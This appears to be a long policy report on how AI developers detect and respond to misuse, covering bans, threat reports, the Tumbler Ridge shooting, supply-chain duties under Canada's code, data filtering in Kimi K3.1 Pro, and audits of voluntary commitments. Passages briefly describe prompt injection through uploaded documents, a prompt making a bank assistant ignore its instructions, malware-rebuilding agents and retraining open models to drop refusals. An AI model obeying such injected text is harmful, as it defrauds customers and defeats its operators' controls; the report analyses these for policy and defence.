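Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, although that includes people who broke its commercial terms or used Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it. Users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, just over 10% of the appeals and about 0.4% of all bans. The true error rate could well be higher, since many people banned by mistake probably don't appeal.

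The fifth step has the widest effect because a better classifier can stop the same trick wherever it is used, while a ban stops only one account. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover the behaviour it found. Canada's developers promise this kind of update.

### What threat reports disclose

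Several developers publish threat reports, which describe some of the misuse they have found. OpenAI began publishing them in February 2024 and had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025).

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that targeted Indonesian men and was probably run from Cambodia. The scammers advertised a fake dating service, had an AI chatbot play a flirtatious receptionist, and then passed the men to human "mentors" who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages asking for money. OpenAI estimated that the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month.

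Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven kinds of misuse over about eight months, including fraud, surveillance, cyberattacks and biological misuse. In one case, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt any malware that had been caught.

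These reports are useful for impact assessments because they replace guesses about malicious users with observations. In another scam described in OpenAI's February report, people posing as lawyers offered to recover fraud victims' money, and used ChatGPT mostly for translation. A company that tested its safeguards only with requests to write a scam letter would miss this use, since a translated message from a fake lawyer can look much like one from a real lawyer.

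The reports are much less useful for judging how well monitoring works. Anthropic acknowledges that its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Even the 832 cyber accounts were only those Anthropic had enough detail to assess thoroughly, so attackers who left few traces are probably underrepresented. About two-thirds of those accounts used AI for attack tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), but the share among all attackers may differ.

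Companies also choose which cases to publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, likely from China. One blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices, and the other had links to accounts spreading false claims about OpenAI. Most of the posts attracted little or no attention. The findings may be accurate, but OpenAI gave a whole report to unsuccessful campaigns against its own industry.

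The most important missing figures concern the company's own performance. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI banned "a cluster" of accounts and one business customer, but didn't say how many accounts there were or how long the scam had been running, so readers can't tell how quickly OpenAI caught it. OpenAI also relied on what the scammers typed and couldn't verify their claimed earnings.

The figures on child sexual abuse are better. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic made 15,079, of which 12,614 came from hash-matching. American law requires companies to report this material to the center when they find it. No such system exists for threats of violence. OpenAI's page also lists government requests for user data, including 28 emergency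 requests, but not the number of times OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: two family members at home, then five pupils and an educator at the secondary school. The attacker then died by suicide.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI saw no "credible and imminent planning", which it required for a referral.

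Some of OpenAI's safety staff had wanted to alert the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, as the force confirmed in *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

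After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second account, despite the company's system for catching banned users who return. A journalist who had investigated the case said in September that OpenAI still hadn't told him whether its software ever flagged that account.

OpenAI detected the danger, reviewed it and banned the user, but the ban didn't keep the user out. Nobody who could have intervened in person knew about the danger. It is impossible to know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack, because they might have visited and found nothing they could act on.

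OpenAI hasn't signed Canada's code, and signing it might have made no difference. Under the code, managers of AI systems promise to apply usage controls "as needed to mitigate harm". A ban is a usage control, so OpenAI could have argued that its ban in June 2025 kept that promise.

### What OpenAI promised, and what happened next

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account to the police under the revised criteria.

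O'Leary wrote that work with outside experts on the criteria had begun "several months ago", but OpenAI didn't answer when journalists asked when the changes took effect, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If they took effect before 10 February, OpenAI already had a banned account on file that met its new standard, and apparently nobody had rechecked it. The letter doesn't mention any review of old cases.

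The following week, Solomon announced commitments from OpenAI after a video call with its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Solomon said Altman had agreed to recheck previously flagged cases and send any that met the new standard to the RCMP. OpenAI would also report on how it identifies high-risk and returning offenders, and Solomon would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine that report.

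Altman apologised to the town in April. By then OpenAI said it had set up a direct channel to the police, according to Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*. The evidence on the other promises is thinner:

| Promise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Direct contact with Canadian police | OpenAI said it had created a channel, as Turki reported |
| More flexible referral criteria, with expert help | OpenAI described them as in use in April |
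| Better detection of banned users who return | OpenAI says it has improved this, according to Vennavally-Rao |
| Directing users to local help | OpenAI said in April that ChatGPT shows local crisis resources |
| Transparency about reports to the police | OpenAI gives no count of them on its transparency page for January to June 2026 |
| Review of older cases | Solomon announced it, but OpenAI didn't specifically confirm it to BetaKit |
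| Report for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine | Neither the report nor the institute's advice appears to be public |

Nearly all the evidence that OpenAI kept its promises comes from OpenAI. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reported British Columbia's lawsuit in September. The province alleges that the company never delivered the promised reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). That is one side's claim in a court case, and it is somewhat at odds with the police channel.

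Canadian authorities have had trouble finding out more. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In October, OpenAI asked a court to review an order from the provincial privacy commissioner's office to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). A company may have sound legal reasons for withholding a user's conversations, but it's harder to see a good reason for not publishing how many users it refers to the police every six months, since that number would reveal nothing about any of them.

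### When should a company call the police?

Canada's privacy law doesn't require companies to report alarming behaviour, so each company sets its own threshold. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, told reporters that the companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and called for a national minimum.

Michael Geist, a professor at the University of Ottawa, disagrees with a lower, mandatory standard. He told BetaKit that people wouldn't want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference between email and a chatbot. The technology commentator Amber Mac replied that chatbots are different because companies design them to be agreeable and persuasive.

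Mac has a point, but the comparison has another problem, because OpenAI was already monitoring conversations and its staff had already reviewed the account. The remaining harm to privacy would come from telling the police, which is serious but less harmful than starting to read everyone's messages. Geist's objection is stronger against a general law, because companies that could be punished for missing a threat would have a reason to scan and keep more data.

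OpenAI had warned that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026). Someone who writes about violent thoughts may be working on a novel, or may be frightened by those thoughts and looking for help. Some people will stop asking for help if they expect a visit from the police.

False alarms are a mathematical problem too, because attackers are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 10 million users in a country and five of them are planning an attack:

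| Threshold | Attackers reported | Other people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 10 |
| Medium | 4 | 1,000 |
| Low | 5 | 10,000 |

The medium threshold wrongly flags only one innocent user in 10,000, yet 250 of every 251 reports are mistaken. Moving from the strict threshold to the medium one finds two more attackers but adds 990 mistaken reports. Moving to the low one finds the last attacker but adds another 9,000, and the police might overlook that person among so many reports.

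The harm from a mistaken report depends on what the police do with it. Finding two killers might justify a thousand quiet conversations, but not a thousand armed raids, some of which could end in deaths. No one outside OpenAI can put real numbers in this table, so the public debate is largely about a trade-off that only the company can measure.

A sensible rule would start with users banned over possible violence, and require the company to get a second opinion from someone outside it on each ban. This would produce far fewer mistakes than reporting every flag. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the account had gone beyond an automated flag, because people had read the material and decided on a ban. OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, but the company still makes the final decision.

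A company can also alert someone other than the police. OpenAI can notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it detects signs of acute distress, and in April it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact. These are good ideas for people who may harm themselves, but they are less reliable for someone planning to harm others, who can decline to name a contact.

Police can also ask OpenAI for information. OpenAI responds to government requests if they follow valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). In the second half of 2025, it received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. But police can only ask about someone they already have a reason to look into, and the argument over Tumbler Ridge is about who should alert them to such a person in the first place.

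Companies also shouldn't be left to decide alone because their incentives have little to do with the right answer. Before the shooting, a company that reported its customers risked losing their trust and gained almost nothing. Since then, a missed attacker can mean lawsuits and a summons to Ottawa, while a mistaken report rarely makes the news. OpenAI's threshold may now be too low, and outsiders can't tell. Other companies' thresholds may differ. In late February, Solomon hadn't yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic about theirs, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

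A legal minimum for referrals, with published counts of how many were made and how many proved justified, would be better than the present arrangement. There would still be tragic mistakes, both missed referrals and unjustified ones, but elected politicians would have to answer for the threshold.

### What one company cannot see

Everything so far assumes that the malicious user has an account with a company that monitors its users. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI tools would lead to more attacks on systems without security updates by 2027.

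Developers can't monitor an open-weight model that attackers run on their own computers. They never see the requests, so they can't flag misuse or close the attackers' accounts. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that these models can't yet run whole hacking campaigns on request but do speed up experts' work.

When access is resold or stolen, a developer can see the activity but not who is behind it. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who stole a company's keys to AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A ban in such a case cuts off the customer whose key was stolen, and the thief switches to another key.

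Attackers can also divide their work among models from different developers. Lawfare describes a hacker who used one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI to break into at least 14 companies. Neither developer would have seen the whole operation in its own records. OpenAI's February report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI learned this only because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports.

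Sharing information between companies would help against misuse that is split across several companies' models and against the use of stolen access. According to Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum announced plans in 2026 to share information beyond its members. But OpenAI and Anthropic both say they share their findings with partners "where appropriate", which lets each company decide what to tell its competitors.

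Sharing does not help against a model that a criminal runs on their own computer. But the NCSC found that the autumn's attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Against this kind of misuse, a hospital that installs its updates on time is better protected than one that relies on an AI company to notice the attacker.

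## Who has to act, the developer or the business that uses the system?

Most businesses that offer an AI assistant run it on another company's model. Because the developer knows the model and the business knows its customers, each can easily assume that the other has dealt with a particular risk. Canada's code gives developers and managers different jobs to try to prevent this.

### How Canada's code divides the work

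Under the safety principle, developers and managers both assess harm, but only developers have to reduce it and guide the companies downstream. Managers monitor the system under a different principle, and when they find a problem they "inform the developer and/or implement usage controls".

Read literally, the code does not require a manager to fix a serious risk that its own assessment finds before launch, because the monitoring measure applies only once the system is available. Even after launch, the words "and/or" let a manager report a problem to the developer without changing anything itself.

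Other parts of the code narrow the gap. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks both developers and managers to work towards having the necessary mitigations in place before deployment. Both also commit to sharing information on risk management with firms in complementary roles, and managers of public systems have to reduce cyber-security risks. A manager that reads the whole code in good faith wouldn't launch a system with a serious known risk, but another could use the table of measures as an excuse to do so.

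The department's guide points out that managers can't mitigate every risk, since they can't repair the model or control everything users do. But that only justifies a narrower duty. The code could have asked managers to reduce the risks that come from their own choices, such as which customer records an AI assistant can open.

The gap is bigger when only one of the two companies has signed the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have not signed it, so a signatory that builds on one of their models cannot rely on the code to get guidance from them.

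### A bank's assistant

Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on another company's model, which it reaches over the internet. The assistant answers questions about accounts, replaces lost cards and updates contact details. This is roughly what each company knows and can change:

| | Model developer | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Knows how it trained the model, which tests the model failed and which attacks have worked elsewhere | Knows what the developer publishes or the contract provides |
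| The user | Sees the conversation at most | Knows the customer's identity, payment history and usual devices |
| The setting | Knows little beyond the fact that its client is a bank | Knows which records the assistant can read and which actions it can take |
| Changes before launch | Can change the training, refusals and classifiers | Can limit the assistant's tools, data and permissions |
| Changes after launch | Can update the model for all its clients, or cut off the bank | Can switch off one feature, freeze an account or phone the customer |

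A bank that connects an AI assistant to its customer records has to foresee the fraud this makes possible. For example, a fraudster with a stolen password could tell the assistant that he has lost his phone on holiday and ask it to change the number on the account. If the assistant changes it, the bank will send its security codes to him. The developer probably never tested for this, because its model had no phone numbers to change until the bank connected it to customer records.

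The bank can also fix this more effectively, by having its own software refuse to change a phone number until the customer confirms on the old phone or visits a branch. The model can't override that rule, however persuasive the fraudster is. Training the model to refuse suspicious requests more often would be less reliable, and would annoy customers who really had lost their phones.

Suppose another fraudster finds a prompt that makes the assistant ignore the bank's instructions and write convincing scam messages in the bank's style. The bank can block that prompt, but the fraudster will try others. Only the developer can fix the underlying weakness, which would also protect every other business that uses the model. But the developer may not know about the weakness until the bank reports it.

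The bank may be a developer too. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada defines developers in its guide as organisations that design and develop AI systems or their components, and accepts that one system can have several developers. A bank that designs its own assistant seems to fit this definition. It would then have to reduce risks, carry out red-teaming and keep an incident database.

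This reading closes much of the gap, except for businesses that buy a finished assistant. The code doesn't specify how much a manager has to build before it becomes a developer. Managers have far fewer measures to follow, so the bank has a reason to call itself only a manager.

### What the developer should tell the bank

Useful guidance would let the bank decide what to use the model for and what protection to add. For this assistant, it might contain the following (the details are invented):

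- **Suitable and unsuitable uses:** The model can explain fees and summarise transactions. It shouldn't give investment advice or decide whether a payment is fraudulent.
- **Known failures:** The model sometimes follows instructions hidden in a document that a user uploads. The developer has tested its refusals thoroughly in English but much less in French.
- **Safeguards already in place:** Classifiers block requests for help with weapons and malware. They don't look for bank fraud.
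- **Safeguards the customer must add:** The bank should confirm identity outside the chat before any change to an account, limit which records the assistant can open, and keep logs of what it does.

The last item is the most likely to prevent an accident. A bank that reads only that a model has "robust safeguards against misuse" may think those safeguards cover fraud.

Canada's safety principle clearly covers suitable uses and existing safeguards. Known failures fall under a transparency measure, which calls for developers to publish the limitations of publicly available systems. No measure explicitly calls for developers to tell customers which safeguards to add.

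The guide for managers suggests that those buying a system require documentation of testing methods and known limitations, and look into the vendor's record on responsible AI. A large bank can write the documentation requirement into a contract, but a small credit union will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) see a general weakness in voluntary measures, which are less likely to reorganise supply chains. Even a well-intentioned company may therefore struggle to keep a promise that depends on other companies.

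*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of how companies report on the G7's Hiroshima code, offers some evidence that niche application providers and advisory firms often knew little about what their suppliers did. Public system cards alone may not tell businesses enough to choose models well. The study suggests that they could choose better if they had safety test results, evidence of outside audits and information on how developers handle incidents.

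### When anyone can download the model

If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it takes over most of the developer's tasks in the table. The developer can't monitor use, cut anyone off or make anyone install a corrected version. Classifiers on the developer's servers no longer offer protection, and other people can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

This keeps customers' conversations on the bank's own systems and prevents the model from changing without the bank's consent, but the bank has to do its own monitoring and filtering. In an article on the open-weight model Kimi K3, TechInformed cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that, before connecting an AI agent to real data, an organisation should decide who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. A bank with a security department can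 manage these responsibilities.

Canada's division of duties depends on having a responsible manager, and a fraudster who downloads the same model won't carry out a manager's duties. A licence helps only a little. Kimi K3's licence lets people modify and redistribute the model but requires some businesses that sell access to it to make a separate agreement with its developer, Moonshot AI. That agreement could include safety conditions, but a criminal would ignore them.

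The developer can therefore best reduce misuse before release, with safeguards that stay in the model. One option is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Refusal training teaches a model not to reveal such material, while filtering the data is meant to keep the model from learning it. Filtering leaves less for an attacker to extract, although someone with suitable data and enough computing power could still train the model on the missing material.

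### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. It had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed security-related data from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

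It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
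| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is the most informative because it comes closest to isolating the effect of the filtering. The filtering cut the score by 9.5 percentage points, doubling the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. Few developers publish a comparison like this.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training. Without filtering, its score would have been 57 points higher than K3's. Filtering removed only about a sixth of that increase, so the company still released a model that was far better at hacking than its last one. The effect was probably limited because writing an exploit takes much the same skill as writing and debugging other software, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering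 might work better for knowledge that is easier to separate, such as how to make a particular toxin, but we can't tell from these figures.

The scores also don't show how many real attacks the filtering would prevent. Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, and a real attacker could make more than three attempts but might not have the source code or a hint. The scores also don't measure how much it would cost to train the missing skill back in. Filtering takes the same skill away from defenders, who use models to find flaws in old code before criminals do.

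Moonshot defended the release by arguing that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so it didn't extend what AI could do in hacking. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives this some support. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, the model did about as well on simulated company networks as an Anthropic model from June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models had done better.

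Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests. Kimi refused none of the institute's hacking tasks, and the testers didn't need to jailbreak or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be harder to break into. Still, an open-weight model can add a lot of risk without being the most capable, because the closed models ahead of it have safeguards that it lacks. A fair baseline for measuring that added risk would be what an attacker could actually get those closed models to do.

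### Does one text suit every company?

A single code that covers a model developer, a bank and a company that publishes its models' weights is likely to fit all of them badly. Wang and colleagues argue this about the White House commitments of 2023, in which every signatory promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft. This protection is vital for a leading laboratory but matters little for a company that mostly uses other companies' models. Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for particular companies or for one layer of the supply chain.

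The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs the reporting scheme for the G7's code, had a similar problem. It asked every organisation the same questions in the first version of its *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. Bogen and colleagues found that eight of the first 24 organisations answered mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or did something else. TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems, although it has signed Canada's code for organisations that develop or manage them.

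On 28 May, the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of its reporting framework, which has separate roles for model developers, application developers and deployers. The application developer role is useful because it describes companies that build products on other people's models, which fit awkwardly into Canada's two categories. More than 50 organisations have pledged to report under the new version, including OpenAI and a preparatory school, so some distinction was necessary.

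About two-thirds of the 31 numbered questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* apply to all three roles. Model developers and application developers each get 30 questions, and a company that only deploys AI gets more than 20. The bank, as both application developer and deployer, would skip only the question on the sources of training data. Some shared questions allow for different answers depending on the role. On severe risks, for example, a model developer can describe dangerous capabilities, while a deployer can describe how serious or reversible the harm would be.

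The OECD doesn't direct deployers to the question about exchanging incident reports with outsiders, and this exemption seems like a mistake. Under Canada's code, telling the developer about problems is one of a manager's main jobs, and a bank will often hear about a fraud before anyone else in the supply chain.

The new version also lets each company rely on the other. In the cyber-security section, a business can answer that it has delegated its responsibilities by contract to its model or infrastructure provider. This makes sense for guarding the provider's servers, but the business can give the same answer about detecting threats from its own staff. There is no question about which safeguards the provider has left to its customers, and the OECD doesn't check the substance of the answers, according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The bank and its supplier could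 both file complete reports while each believed the other was watching for fraud.

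## Have signatories done what they promised?

Outsiders have tested very few of the promises in these codes. The best evidence, on the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, suggests that the average signatory could publicly document about half of what it had promised. Nobody seems to have checked how well signatories of Canada's code have done.

### The White House commitments of 2023

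Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. Red-team their models, using both staff and outside experts. The tests should cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias.
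2. Share information with governments and other companies about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Protect the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models from theft, including theft by insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them.
6. Publish reports on what their models can and can't do, which uses are appropriate, and what the safety tests found.
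7. Do research on societal risks, support their trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children.
8. Help develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens to understand and benefit from it.

The July text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If that frontier moves, the text would never have covered the models of a company that always stayed just behind the leader. The September text instead compared each new model with the company's own best one, which is a much better rule.

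The White House did not set up a way to monitor the companies, and only the sixth commitment included any public reporting. The commitments stayed in place after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the text. For each company, they searched blog posts, technical reports, system cards and policies up to 31 December 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator. They used only what the companies had published, not leaks or press reports, so each company controlled the evidence about its own conduct.

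Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team discussed the other 117. That rate is less impressive than it sounds, because two people scoring by coin toss would agree half the time. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to vague commitments. This is plausible, since reasonable people could differ over whether a company has "empowered" a team.

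The mean score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta scored 67%, IBM 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Most of the others scored a little under 40%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The indicators most relevant to safety show how unevenly companies documented their work:

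| What the company's public documents showed | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate uses of its model | 15 |
| Red-teaming by outsiders | 8 |
| Red-teaming by staff | 7 |
| Results of safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |
| Red-teaming of all the named risks | 2 |
| Sharing of non-public information with a government | 2 |
| A programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

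Nearly every signatory has a list of banned uses, unsurprisingly, since one takes little effort to write. Testing a model for every named risk takes time and specialists, and the results may be embarrassing.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed red-teaming of all the named risks. Google described tests for weapons and societal risks, but didn't get the point because the tests didn't cover tool use. The scorers may have been more generous to Anthropic. They justified its point by citing national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use or models that copy themselves.

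Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with a mean of 17%. Eleven scored zero, and none got full marks. This commitment matters for preventing malicious use because a thief could misuse a stolen model as freely as an open-weight one.

### What a missing document proves

Wang and colleagues scored missing evidence as zero, so a company that kept a promise without publishing anything about it got the same score as one that ignored the promise. They acknowledge this and defend it on the grounds that the companies had made their commitments in public and said they supported transparency.

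A zero is stronger evidence of inaction on some commitments than on others. A reward for reporting weaknesses doesn't work well if nobody has heard of it, so the eight companies that scored zero on that commitment probably had little to offer. But a company has good reason to keep quiet about the details of a programme for catching disloyal employees. Even so, at least one company met each of the indicators on protecting model weights, so it must be possible to publish something without helping thieves.

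IBM had employees red-team its Granite model and hired another company to do so too, but it scored zero on all three red-teaming indicators because it gave too little detail. It did earn a point under public reporting for publishing its red-teaming results. Cohere earned its point for outside red-teaming by taking part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. These scores don't show that Cohere's models faced tougher outside testing than IBM's.

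Some companies received points on indicators that didn't apply to them. The commitment to mark AI-generated content had the highest mean score, at 92%, but half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those companies received all four marking points by default. Without those four indicators, Cohere's overall score falls from 43% to 35% and IBM's from 53% to 46%. Scoring each company only on the indicators that applied to it would have been better.

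Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a good step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation. So the scores contain errors in both directions, and we can't assume that a company did better than its score.

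Companies' own claims were not reliable evidence that they had kept their commitments. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers had already counted that material as public reporting. Salesforce took credit for a scheme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

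### Did signing change anything?

The study measured what companies could show at the end of 2024. It has no scores from before they signed or for companies that never signed, so it can't show what difference the commitments made. A company selling access to a powerful model has other reasons to test it, including the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity.

Early signatories scored higher, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and everyone else 41%. But the Forum's six members are all the July signatories except Inflection, so the two comparisons divide the companies in almost the same way. Inflection scored only 37%, which suggests that signing early doesn't explain the higher scores.

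The most likely explanation is that the biggest developers publish more about their models. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. The Forum's members also had a small advantage, because membership could earn a company up to two of the 30 points for sharing information.

An earlier check also depended on what companies chose to disclose. On the first anniversary of the commitments, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues report that the answers showed progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less progress on sharing information, public reporting and rewards for outsiders. This broadly matches their own results.

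Large American AI companies had signed another code of conduct by 30 September 2026, the day after President Trump met AI company leaders at the White House (Noovo Info's *Tout savoir sur le code de bonne conduite signé par les géants* (2026)). Researchers could learn much more about whether signing changes what companies do if they record what the signatories are doing now, and do so again in a year or two for both signatories and non-signatories.

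### What companies say about themselves

The G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor voluntary adoption of the G7's Hiroshima code, which led to the reporting framework that companies now fill in. The first analysis of their answers, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, came out in September 2025 and covers 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce (OECD, 2025).

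All of the first 19 organisations to report said they used several layers of protection, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, and some said they used outside audits or expert panels to check their risk management. In the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models described thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger companies tended to have more advanced methods for assessing risks to society as a whole.

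There were also gaps. Companies that sell to consumers tend to publish system cards, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclose information in contracts that the public can't read. Organisations often worked with governments and universities, but less with civil society groups. Few beyond some large firms used watermarks or similar technical marks. The 92% in the White House study overstates the use of these marks because it came partly from companies that had nothing to mark.

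The OECD announced these results by saying that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports can't establish that because they describe practices without testing them. A company could truthfully report several layers of protection whether its safeguards fail within 10 minutes or hold for days.

Reporting was also voluntary. A company that had done little could choose not to report, so the 20 organisations that did had probably done more than is typical of the industry.

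Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because it could "penalise honesty" and put others off. A company that admits to a failed test may indeed look worse than one that never ran it. But readers need some way to compare companies to see which are falling behind, and the OECD accepts that the first reports were sometimes hard to compare. Ranking companies on whether they answered a question fully, rather than on how good the answer made them look, would avoid much of the problem.

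The OECD planned to use reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next review, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. That review doesn't appear to have come out by early December. Anthropic and Google both took part in the first round, but neither was on the OECD's May list of organisations that had pledged to use the new version (OECD, 2026). They may have reported since.

### Independent ratings

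Independent raters can give a company a bad mark that it would not give itself. But they still depend heavily on what companies publish, and they often measure something other than whether a company did what it promised.

The organisation SaferAI scored 12 of the safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

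These marks are low partly because the standard is demanding. AI developers have not had the decades that aviation has had to learn from accidents. But a company that adopted the best existing practices from across the 12 frameworks would score 51%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. The biggest gap was in governance. For example, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, which requires no new science.

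Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, not what they did, so a careless company with a detailed framework would score higher than a careful one with a vague framework. The scores are more useful as a measure of how much the companies have promised, which for most of them isn't much.

The newest broad rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. It sorted this evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades.

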